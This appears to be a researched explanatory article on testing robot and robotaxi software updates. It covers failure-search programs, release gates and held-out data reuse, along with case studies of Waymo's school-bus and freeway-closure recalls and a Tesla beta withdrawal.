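For example, the ball-picking arm might fail only when the ball lies in a narrow strip along the edge of the table, where it lands in 0.5% of ordinary runs. A search may need a few hundred tests to find the strip. If it then keeps trying slightly different positions there, 80% of its 1,000 tests could fail, although the failure rate in use is 0.5%. Another program or a longer search would change the 80% without affecting the failure rate in use. To estimate that rate, the developer has to treat the strip as a region, test it separately and check logs for how often the ball lands there.

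Search results also contain many near-duplicates. CureFuzz, a search program by He and colleagues, found an average of 295 crashes of the simulated car, but these fell in only 10 grid cells when each variable was divided into five bins, and in 89 when each was divided into a hundred.

A search that finds no failures is encouraging, especially if the same program has found failures in similar policies. But the zero-failure bound doesn't apply, because the search's tests are neither independent nor drawn from the deployment distribution. The Good-Turing estimate has the same problem. *STADS* (2018), which develops the comparison between software testing and the discovery of species, examines how biased the estimate becomes when a search adapts to earlier results.

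### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more failures with its familiarity score than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious bugs in the original program. In one task, for instance, it stored the final states of runs instead of their starting states. They rewrote the program and tested seven policies, with 5,000 tests per method each time.

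Both versions of the search found more failures than random testing on six of the seven policies. The version without the familiarity score always found at least as many failures as the version with it, including 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 33% more on a simulated car. Calculating the score also more than doubled the running time on most policies. None of the settings tested for the score justified using it.

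Neither version did better than random testing on the seventh policy, which landed a simulated spacecraft and failed in about 0.5% of runs. This was the most reliable policy in the study, and a developer close to release is likely to have one like it. The failures were not spread evenly over the starting conditions, so a better search might have used this unevenness to find more of them.

The coverage results for CureFuzz are more favourable. CureFuzz uses two small neural networks to measure how unfamiliar a state is. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on states that have already occurred. If the prediction is poor, the state is probably new. To compare CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and another method, G-Model, He and colleagues measured coverage on a grid with five bins per variable. For the walking robot, they instead measured the share of possible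 terrain sequences covered.

| Policy | Coverage (%): MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | Crashes: MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car trained by trial and error | 7.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 120 | 158 | 295 |
| Car trained on expert driving | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 86 | 113 | 181 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5.3 | 6.7 | 11 | 183 | 138 | 268 |
| Three agents avoiding each other | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.059 | 52 | 185 | 85 |
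| Two-legged walking robot | 0.065 | 0.011 | 0.42 | 126 | 281 | 658 |

CureFuzz had the highest coverage on all five policies and found the most crashes on four. But of the other two methods, the one with lower coverage found more crashes on four of the five policies (or three, with ten bins per variable). The clearest case is the task with three agents, where G-Model found the most crashes despite having the lowest coverage. The crashes G-Model found were concentrated near the edges of the permitted area, while those CureFuzz found were more spread out.

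CureFuzz may also have succeeded for other reasons. It favours starting states with low rewards as well as unfamiliar ones, and its calculations are much faster than MDPFuzz's (0.008 seconds against 0.855 for the first car). Since every search had the same time limit, CureFuzz could run more tests.

The two studies support searching for failures but not treating high coverage as a goal in itself. Coverage is still useful for showing which situations no test has reached. Developers can also train on the failures that a search finds. After He and colleagues did this, a new search with CureFuzz found 73% fewer failures.

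### Test sets for many policies

A search usually produces tests for one policy, but a developer who releases regular updates needs tests that are informative for later versions too. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) select such tests in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* by running a group of policies from each candidate starting state. They discard a state if every policy fails, because the task may be impossible from there. Otherwise, they measure the state's difficulty as the share of policies that fail. To keep the tests varied, they sort them by how confident the policies are and how much their paths differ, and keep only the hardest test of each kind.

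The experiments used four small video games, with 15 policies to select the tests and 20 others to evaluate them. When selection started from failures that MDPFuzz had found, the 20 evaluation policies failed 5 to 17 percentage points more often on tests selected by 15 policies than on tests selected by one. Keeping only one test of each kind raised the number of different observations per test from about 2 to 31 in Space Invaders, but lowered it slightly in Breakout.

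The experiment also shows that a raw count of failures can be misleading. Depending on the game, 38% to 89% of the failures selected with a single policy were confirmed to be avoidable. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the others were impossible for any policy to avoid. They may be right, but 15 similar policies could also all fail from the same state because they share a weakness.

Reusing a test set makes updates easier to compare, but the release test still needs fresh held-out states. The tests in the reused set were chosen for their difficulty, so the failure rate on them doesn't estimate how often the policy will fail in use.

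### Choosing a small test to stand for a large one

When running a full test on every version is impractical, a developer can look for a few cases that give nearly the same scores as the full test. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh et al., 2023) presents a method for this called RPOSST. It runs a set of existing policies on every test case, then treats the choice of cases as a game. One player picks a few cases and their weights, and the other looks for a policy whose score on the small test would be far from its score on the full test.

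Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023) gives an example with five policies and five test cases. If the developer can run only one case, a case that separates the stronger policies from the weaker ones is a better choice than the hardest case, which only the best policy passes. Policy 3 scores −1 on the hardest case but averages 0.4 over all five, an error of 1.4. The largest error on the other case is 0.6.

The full method also allows for uncertainty about how much each case will matter. It draws N combinations of a policy and a set of weights for the full test, and the second player chooses the k combinations on which the small test does worst. If k = 1 and N = 100, the small test has to do well even on the worst of the 100 combinations, whereas if k = N it only has to do well on average.

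The largest application was to the racing game Gran Turismo, where each test case was a race against one of 46 opponents. RPOSST selected two of them. One was a fairly weak driver that the best policies nearly always beat, and the other won about half its races. Testing against these two identified the same three strongest policies as testing against all 46, with 1/23 of the testing.

That saving is useful during training, when a developer may want to compare hundreds of versions. However, the guarantee depends on the policies used to choose the cases. Morrill and colleagues can extend it to future candidates only if those candidates behave like mixtures of the earlier policies, and a candidate with a new kind of failure may not. All the methods they compared also made larger errors when a collision counted as −1 than when only wins counted.

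A small test can also closely match the average score over all cases while missing a serious danger. If a candidate works in 45 equally weighted cases but always knocks over a glass in the 46th, its average score falls by only about 2 percentage points. A two-case test that leaves out the glass case would still estimate that average with a small error. The developer can give the glass case more weight when choosing the test cases, or always include it, but only if they already know about the hazard.

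## Deciding whether the new policy replaces the old one

Suppose the candidate policy for the ball-picking arm succeeds in 130 of 200 test runs and the current policy in 126. The gate is the rule for deciding from test results like these whether to release the candidate. The developer should write it before the first run, like the rest of the test plan.

### The four choices in a gate

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, describe a gate by four choices. The examples are for an arm that does ten tasks.

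| Choice | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required gain, τ | How much the average over all tasks must improve | 2 points |
| Tolerated loss, η | How far any single task may fall | 3 points |
| Reference | The version whose task scores set the limit | The current policy, or the first one released |
| Test data | Where the test runs start | New placements each time, or a fixed set |

The candidate passes if it meets two conditions:

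average of candidate − average of current policy ≥ τ

score of candidate on task c ≥ score of reference on task c − η, for every task c

Many gates check only the first condition, with τ = 0. The second condition matters most when some scores measure safety or when a gain on one task cannot make up for a loss on another.

### Self-improvement with and without a gate

In each round of their self-practice experiments, Wang and colleagues ran the candidate policy and its parent from the same 200 new placements, 20 for each of ten tasks. The candidate replaced its parent if it succeeded at least as often overall, no matter how much worse it did on any single task.

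To measure the gate's effect, they chose a training method that tended to make the policy worse, in which the policy copied its own successful attempts. They ran it three times with the gate and three times accepting every update. These are the average success rates on the official states of LIBERO-Spatial, the task group that varies the layout:

| | Start | After six rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
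| With the gate | 60.2% | 58.0% | −2.2 points |
| Without the gate | 59.3% | 45.5% | −13.8 points |

On 1,000 fresh placements, the gated policies scored 8.4 points higher than the ungated ones. On LIBERO-Goal, which varies the goal, they scored 15.5 points higher. The gated run did better in every pair on both groups. In the worst case, an additional ungated run fell to 1.2%, while the matching gated run ended at 55.1%.

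The gate limited the damage from a bad training method but could not make the method work. It can also pass a bad update by chance. When the training method stayed the same, the difference in gate scores between a candidate and its parent had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If all of that variation is noise, a candidate that is really 3 points worse than its parent passes about one time in five.

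One accepted update illustrates the problem. In some runs, a language model also proposed changes to the training method, and the gate compared two candidates with the parent in each round. In the fifth round of one LIBERO-Spatial run, a candidate trained with a higher learning rate scored 68.0%, and the other scored 62.5%. The gate accepted the higher-scoring candidate and no later updates. The final policy succeeded in 54.2% of attempts from the official states, compared with 59.0% for the final policy from a matching run in which the training method never changed.

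The comparison is between two separate runs, so it doesn't show that the accepted policy was worse than the one it replaced. The two runs were also almost level on fresh placements (63.7% and 63.9%). Both facts weaken the evidence against the gate. But having two candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If both are exactly as good as the parent, one of them will get the highest score about two times in three.

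Another run failed in a way the gate score did not show. Wang and colleagues continued three LIBERO-Goal runs beyond the sixth round. In one, the share of successful practice attempts fell from 58% to 32% in the next round, then to 10%, and eventually to 3%, but the retained policy still scored about 65% at the gate. The two rates may have differed because the policy chose its actions partly at random during practice, to produce varied attempts, but always took the most probable action in gate runs.

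The gate protected the policy in use by rejecting all but one of the later candidates trained on the failing practice data. But the policy had stopped improving, and its steady score did not show why. Wang and colleagues disclose that they excluded this run after seeing the collapse, so the 7.6-point advantage they report over conventional training is an average of the two runs that kept working. A developer who relies on repeated practice should track the practice results as well as the gate score.

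### When reused test data stop being held out

If Wang and colleagues had used the same 200 placements in every round, each decision would have favoured policies that happened to suit those placements, and later candidates would have inherited that advantage.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how large this effect can be. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by a coin flip, and held out half of the examples. They then looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the training half, kept those with a similar correlation in the held-out half, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Because the labels were random, any classifier should be right about half the time on new examples, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out half. Each number had been selected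 partly for a small chance correlation with the held-out labels, and combining 500 of them added these correlations together.

Thresholdout limits what the analyst learns about the held-out data. A program compares the score on the training data with the score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more scores. The held-out set can therefore be used for a very large number of checks, provided that few of them uncover overfitting.

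*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A team can cheat without knowing anything about the problem by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score above 50%, and taking a majority vote among them. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the vote's score exceeds its true accuracy by an amount that grows like √(k/n). The Ladder algorithm prevents this by publishing a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. The leaderboard's worst-case error then grows only as a power of log k.

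A gate that returns only "pass" or "fail" and passes only clear improvements works much the same way. Blum and Hardt suggest this is why reusing test data sometimes does little harm in practice. The real competition they analysed had 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams and showed little overfitting.

Hamm and Zhang calculate how many more test cases such a gate needs when its test set is reused. If the developer sees only the decisions, and the gate passes at most k of T candidates, there are at most (T + 1)ᵏ possible histories of decisions. A bound that holds for all of these histories also holds for the one that occurs. By their formulas, for twelve monthly decisions with at most four releases, a reused set needs about 2.8 times as many test cases as a fresh one to achieve 95% confidence over the year with the same required gain.

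Reuse is therefore not worthwhile for a simulated robot. New placements take no effort to generate, and most of the computation goes into running the policies. With fresh placements, the current policy has to run again each month, which doubles the work, but that is still less than the 2.8 times as much work that reuse requires. Reuse makes more sense for data that nobody can redraw, such as logs of real accidents. The calculation also assumes that the developers learn nothing from the tests except the decisions, so it no longer applies if they watch the failed runs and fix what they see.

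Experiments with language models and AI agents give mixed results on reusing test data. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), every update accepted by a method called REUSE was a real improvement, while another method accepted 71 updates that were not, even with 10,000 test cases. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), stricter acceptance rules improved single decisions on fresh data but not whole runs that reused a selection set. The paper recommends also reporting a score on data not used for selection. In its example, this check used 64 such items and took a tenth as much evaluation as the candidates did.

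### How small losses add up

Even with fresh test data for each update, small losses on one task can add up. Suppose the first version of the arm's policy succeeds in 90% of runs on a task that involves moving a glass. Each of five updates lowers that success rate by 2 points and raises the rate on the other nine tasks by 1 point, so the average over all ten rises by 0.7 points each time. Each update stays within the tolerated loss of 3 points, but after all five the policy succeeds in only 80% of runs on the glass task.

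| Update | Success on the glass task | Loss against the current version | Loss against the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 86% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 84% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 82% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 80% | 2 points | 10 points |

A gate that compares each candidate with the current version passes all five. After the fifth, the average has risen by 3.5 points, but the arm fails the glass task twice as often as at the start. A gate that compares each candidate with the first version has a fixed limit of 87%, so it passes the first update and rejects the second. The developer then has to find an update that keeps the other gains without the loss.

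Hamm and Zhang prove both halves of this in general. When the reference is the current version, k updates can lower one task by k · η, while each of them passes. When the reference is the first version, no version in use can fall further below it than

η + 2ε, where ε = √(ln(2Km/δ) / (2n))

Here K is the number of tasks, m the number of policies tested together, n the number of runs per task and δ the allowed chance of error in one decision. The bound doesn't grow with the number of updates. They also propose a stricter reference, the best score any released version has reached on each task. If an early update had raised the score on the glass task to 95%, the limit under this reference would be 92% instead of 87%.

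The bound needs a lot of data. A gate the size of Wang and colleagues' has two policies, ten tasks and 20 runs per task. With δ = 5%, ε is then 41 points, so the guarantee is useless. Reducing 2ε to 10 points takes about 1,340 runs per task. With 20 runs, a single failure changes a task's score by 5 points, so a 2-point loss can't be detected.

The formula covers the worst case, and a fixed reference can help with much less data than the formula requires. Hamm and Zhang simulated improvement over 300 decisions, with six task categories, 100 test items in each and a tolerated loss of 5 points. The updates often raised scores in some categories and lowered them in others. When the gate compared candidates with the current version, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20 to 58% of runs, depending on the problem. This happened in fewer than 1% of runs when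 the reference was the first version or the best past scores.

Hamm and Zhang's other experiments used prompts for a language model rather than robots. In each run, a model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problem. Without a check on separate categories, 13 of 30 runs at some point used a prompt that had lost more than 20 points on one category, although its average had risen. This happened in none of 30 runs with either fixed limits or limits based on past records. It also happened in none of the 15 runs that compared each new prompt with the current version, so this experiment doesn't confirm that losses accumulate. Hamm and Zhang attribute this to the runs being short, with only about four accepted updates each.

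All 13 losses had disappeared by the final prompt, so a test of the last version alone would have missed them. For a robot that works while it is being updated, every released version matters, because a later improvement doesn't undo damage an earlier version caused, such as a broken glass.

A fixed reference protects only what the developer measures. Hamm and Zhang mention an update that removes one of several safeguards against the same failure. The remaining safeguards still prevent the failure, so no score changes and the gate does not reject the update.

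### Trying the candidate in use

A developer can also decide after release, by deploying the candidate for a limited period and keeping the old policy ready. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, do this with a system called ROBO-COP. A language model writes short programs that combine a learned policy, π0.5, with scripted motions. The system collects successful parts of its own attempts, trains a candidate on them, and tests it in up to 25 further attempts at the task.

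During this trial window, the candidate goes first on the skills it was trained to improve. If it fails, the program can fall back on the current policy or a scripted motion. ROBO-COP adopts the candidate at the end only if

1. the task success rate in the window is no more than 10 points below the current policy's recent rate,
2. the candidate completes skills gained in earlier updates at rates no more than 10 points below the current policy's, where there are enough attempts to compare, and
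3. an AI reviewer, using the program's logs and a visual judge's verdicts, confirms that the candidate itself performed the new skills.

The third condition is necessary because the fallback can complete a task after the candidate has failed. If the candidate fails repeatedly at its main skill, the system can end the window early, but only to reject the candidate. The system also discards any candidate that took part in fewer than five attempts.

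ROBO-COP rejected 5 of 12 candidate policies on ten simulated tasks. On held-out starting states, it succeeded in 73.8% of runs, compared with 64.8% for the same system with an unchanged policy. A version that retrained every 30 attempts and deployed every new policy reached 65.8%. The trial windows did not lower success during use, which averaged 73.2% over 100 attempts per task, compared with 68.7% with the unchanged policy.

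It is unclear how much of the 9-point gain comes from the gate, because ROBO-COP also decides when training is worthwhile. More than half of the gain comes from one block-sorting task, on which the system with the unchanged policy fell to 6%. Without that task, the gain is 4 points. On three of the six tasks where ROBO-COP adopted an update, it finished 6 to 18 points below the system with the unchanged policy. The updates may not have caused those lower results, since the two systems also built up different memories of what had worked, but passing the gate did not guarantee a better result.

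A window of 25 attempts is too short to detect even large drops in the success rate reliably. If the current policy succeeds in 70% of attempts, a candidate needs at least 15 successes to meet the first condition. A candidate with a true success rate of 50% would meet it about 21% of the time, while one that matches the current policy's 70% would fail it about 10% of the time. The other conditions catch some of the bad candidates. But losses can also accumulate over several updates, because ROBO-COP compares each candidate with the current policy. Training every candidate from the original network may reduce this risk.

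Zhang and colleagues also tested three tasks on a real arm, with windows of 10 attempts and 20 held-out trials per task. ROBO-COP adopted an update on the first task, where it succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 35% for the unchanged policy. On the second task it rejected the candidate, and both systems succeeded in 40% of trials. On the third it never trained. When the researchers forced an update on that task and released it untested, it succeeded in 4 of 20 trials (20%) instead of 8 (40%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

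The fallback can pick up a ball the candidate drops, but it can't undo an injury. The study measured task success, not harm, and 25 attempts without an accident would only put an upper bound of about 11% on the accident rate. A trial window is therefore a reasonable last step for a candidate that has already passed safety tests elsewhere, but it is a poor substitute for those tests.

The decision also applies only to the combination of parts the developer tested. In *When Experience Helps or Hinders*, Dong, Saint-Germain and daCunha (2026) studied simulated robots in which a language model revised the movement settings and a separate controller learned to carry them out. The same revision improved navigation with a less-trained controller but worsened it with a more-trained one. If the controller keeps learning after release, an update that passed may need another test.

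### Good updates that a strict gate rejects

A stricter gate stops more bad updates but also more good ones. The table shows how often a candidate would pass a 200-placement gate like Wang and colleagues' if the measured difference varies around the true difference with a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

| Gate | Truly 3 points worse | Equally good | Truly 3 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows a drop of 5 points | 72% | 93% | 99% |
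| Must match or beat the current policy | 19% | 50% | 81% |
| Must gain 3.4 points | 3% | 16% | 45% |
| Must gain 6.8 points | 0.2% | 2% | 13% |

The strictest gate almost never passes a worse candidate, but it rejects seven out of eight candidates that are truly 3 points better. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires more test runs.

Wang and colleagues compared the first two gates over twelve rounds, using a training method that worked. Their relaxed gate also rejected any candidate that scored more than 5 points below the original policy. It finished 0.3 to 1.7 points ahead of the strict gate, a difference that may be due to chance. The exact threshold therefore seems to matter little when most updates are harmless. They did not try the relaxed gate with the harmful training method, where the threshold would have mattered more.

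Requiring a gain large enough for a formal guarantee can stop almost all progress. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations with 100 test items per category, the guarantee required a gain of 19 points, and the gate accepted one update in 18,000 runs. A moderate requirement did better in their experiments with prompts. Starting from an already good prompt, a gate with no required gain accepted 120 updates, 54 of which brought no improvement on separate test data. Requiring a gain of one standard error cut the number to 39, with almost the same final improvement (3.4 points instead of 3.7). Requiring two standard errors reduced the final improvement to 1.3 points.

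Checking each task separately can also reduce the overall improvement. In the simulations where tasks conflicted strongly, the gate with a fixed starting reference gained 13 to 20 points less on average than one that accepted any improvement in the average. Some of that additional gain would have come from making the policy worse at a task that used to work, which the developer may want to prevent.

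Keeping the old policy can also cause harm. Suppose the current policy knocks over a glass in 2% of runs and the candidate in 1%. At 100 pick-ups a day, rejecting the candidate for a month means about 30 extra broken glasses. Mistakenly releasing a candidate with a 3% rate would also break about 30 extra glasses in a month, so if breakages are the only concern, there is little reason to demand strong proof of improvement. If the candidate moves faster and might injure someone, a mistaken release could do more harm than a mistaken rejection, and a strict limit on harm makes sense even if it delays some good updates. After a rejection, it is still possible to collect more data and test a new candidate. ROBO-COP did this on four simulated tasks where it had rejected the first candidate, and adopted the next one on three of them.

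## What happened after tested updates were released

Few robot developers publish what an update did after its release. Makers of driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are an exception in the United States because they must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. The best-documented cases concern Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. A robotaxi's driving software has many more parts than the ball-picking policy, but each new release must also pass a test before it replaces the current version.

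### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo runs each release through simulated traffic conflicts, such as another car running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out of a crowd. It draws these conflicts from its own driving, police crash records, dashcam recordings and experts' knowledge of the areas it serves. Staff often act out a conflict on a closed track and record it. They can then change the other road users' positions or speeds in the simulator to make a crash harder to avoid. Waymo compares the results with those of earlier software versions and with a model of a driver who is sober, awake and always watching the conflict, which no real driver manages all the time.

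This test covers conflicts that someone else starts, and it scores crashes and likely injuries. Software that illegally drives past a school bus without hitting anyone would lose no points, so other tests have to check for such violations.

Collision avoidance is one of twelve release criteria. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, who work at Waymo, describe them all:

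| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and the possible harm |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements |
| Collision avoidance | Crashes and injuries in conflicts that others start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers |
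| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Scores on test scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |
| Risk management | Known risks that remain after fixes |
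| Field safety | New hazards that appear on the road |

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies these criteria before safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle models. It sets the targets before each evaluation. A specialist for each method then writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides.

Waymo weighs the twelve results together without using a formula. One failing measure seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, although single events have blocked releases. This approach lets Waymo consider dangers that no score captures. But Favarò and colleagues publish no targets, so outsiders can't tell how close a release came to failing or how often the process would let a bad one through. Some of the evidence also comes from driving by earlier releases, and it is relevant only where the new release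 behaves as they did.

### A regression at school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo explains how its cars came to break this rule in its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Cars with this release sometimes stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while the signals were still active.

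The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction and moved it on. It had not done this before, so the regression came from the interaction between the feature and the new predictions. A test of the new predictions alone might even have shown an improvement.

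Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then kept going. The same day in Atlanta, a car stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the press and opened an investigation on 17 October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

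Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, the company decided to release a correction before the next regular update, and between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. A week later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on the regulator's behalf whether a fix existed and whether Waymo would file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December. The recall formally reported a defect that the company had already addressed by software, so no car had to go to a workshop. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

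Waymo described its testing before the rollout of the fix only as "successful validation". The recall report gives no number of real or simulated bus encounters and no pass mark. NHTSA had requested such details on 3 December in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which asked for every related test with its measures and results, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

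The recall report also doesn't explain how the August release passed its tests. The tests may have included too few stopped buses, or the simulated buses may not have behaved in the way that triggered the fault. Some test runs may also have failed while the overall score still met its target. Running the August release and its predecessor on the same simulated bus stops would have been a good way to look for the fault, if those stops included the trigger.

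### Violations after the update

On 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place to solve the problem. The district's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school bus hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo refused, saying it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

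The five violations are weaker evidence against the update than they look, because some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations to between 19 August and 14 November, and the rollout ended on 17 November.

That doesn't explain the violations that followed. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In early December, the district had provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo ran tests there with two cars for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. Such a session can show whether the software recognises different kinds of bus lights, but even a test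 without errors would have applied only to stops in a parking lot.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, is examining the Austin incidents. Its preliminary account of one, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different sequence of events from the recall report's. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

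Correcting the software's priorities might not have prevented this, because a person gave the car a wrong answer. A simulation in which remote assistants always answer correctly would not reproduce the error either. If a car asks for help at 10% of bus stops and the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, the car will wrongly pass about 1 bus in 1,000 even if its own decisions are perfect. The release test therefore has to include the assistants, or at least realistic errors in their answers. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the incident.

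### The regulator's query about the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, which examines whether a recall's remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also look for the causes of incidents after the update. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The agency keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

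Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the company had updated every affected car. The regulator has not found that the update failed, and the causes of the later incidents are still under investigation. Some of those incidents may come from the original fault, and others may resemble the case with the remote assistant.

Knowing that most of the incidents happened after the fix isn't enough to tell whether they became more or less frequent. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks between mid-September and the end of the rollout, and 30 afterwards. If the 30 were spread over the roughly 36 school weeks up to the query, the weekly rate fell by more than 60%. If they all happened in the first nine weeks after the update, the rate rose by half. The dates of the incidents would show which happened, although the number of cars on the road also changed.

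Even with dates, calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times the cars met a stopped school bus. Miles driven are a poor substitute for that count. Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week in October 2025, but many of those miles were at times or on streets with no school buses.

The same gap makes it hard to check Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers. The Austin district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 violations, over a similar period, are about 0.7% of that. This would be about a quarter of the average rate if its cars made up 3% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but more than three times the average rate if they made up 0.2%. The 24 violations also include some from before the update, while Waymo's claim covers only the period after it.

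The number of citations also depends on how often the cars meet school buses and whether violations are recorded. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that known violations come from places where school buses carry enforcement cameras, as all 519 of Austin's do. Elsewhere, a car may break the rule unrecorded. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March. Waymo's reply would be much stronger evidence if it included a count of legal stops at buses with cameras. For instance, if there were 3,000 independent stops and no violations, the failure rate in those conditions would probably be below 0.1%.

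### Two recalls over closed freeways

Waymo issued recalls in June and November 2026, and the defect behind the first may have returned after its remedy. The June recall followed 13 incidents, which Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

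Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, and it sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing an update on 16 June. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

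Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight Waymo cars had incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and that three more incidents followed on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the November recall.

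The two recalls cover nearly the same behaviour. In June, NHTSA wrote that the software might let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. In November, Waymo said that a car might inadvertently enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, according to the summary in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. So this kind of failure happened again after an update meant to prevent it.

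It is less clear whether the underlying defect was the same, because neither account of the November recall gives a technical cause. The November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. The June update might have corrected only one of that recall's two causes, or the autumn incidents might have had a new cause.

Once developers have corrected the software with the 13 spring incidents in mind, those incidents no longer count as held-out data. Developers need to test the remedy on other closures, with different signs, cone spacings and traffic.

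### A fault outside the learned policy

An update can also fail because of the software around a learned policy, as Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3 did in October 2021. Tesla released it late on a Saturday to a limited group of early-access drivers. The next morning, drivers reported false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking, and Tesla withdrew the update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) covers 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault.

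The fault appeared only when a car woke from one of two standby modes in which one of its two computer chips was asleep. The chips then failed to communicate properly, so the neural networks that process video ran less consistently than they should. As a result, the system could misjudge the speed of other vehicles and brake unnecessarily. Replaying recorded drives to the networks would probably not have revealed the fault, since it was not in the networks. A test had to start with the car in one of those standby modes.

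Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off the warnings and automatic braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. By that evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault. They tested a correction overnight and could not trigger the fault again, and Tesla began installing the correction on Monday morning. Because the fault was reproducible, this retest was much better evidence that the correction worked than the same number of ordinary drives would have been.

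### Staged release and monitoring

A staged release puts the new version on part of the fleet first, so a fault the tests missed can affect fewer people. Favarò and colleagues describe other limits Waymo can set, including total miles and the cities and weather in which the cars may drive. Additional monitoring during the rollout shows whether the release performs as expected from the tests.

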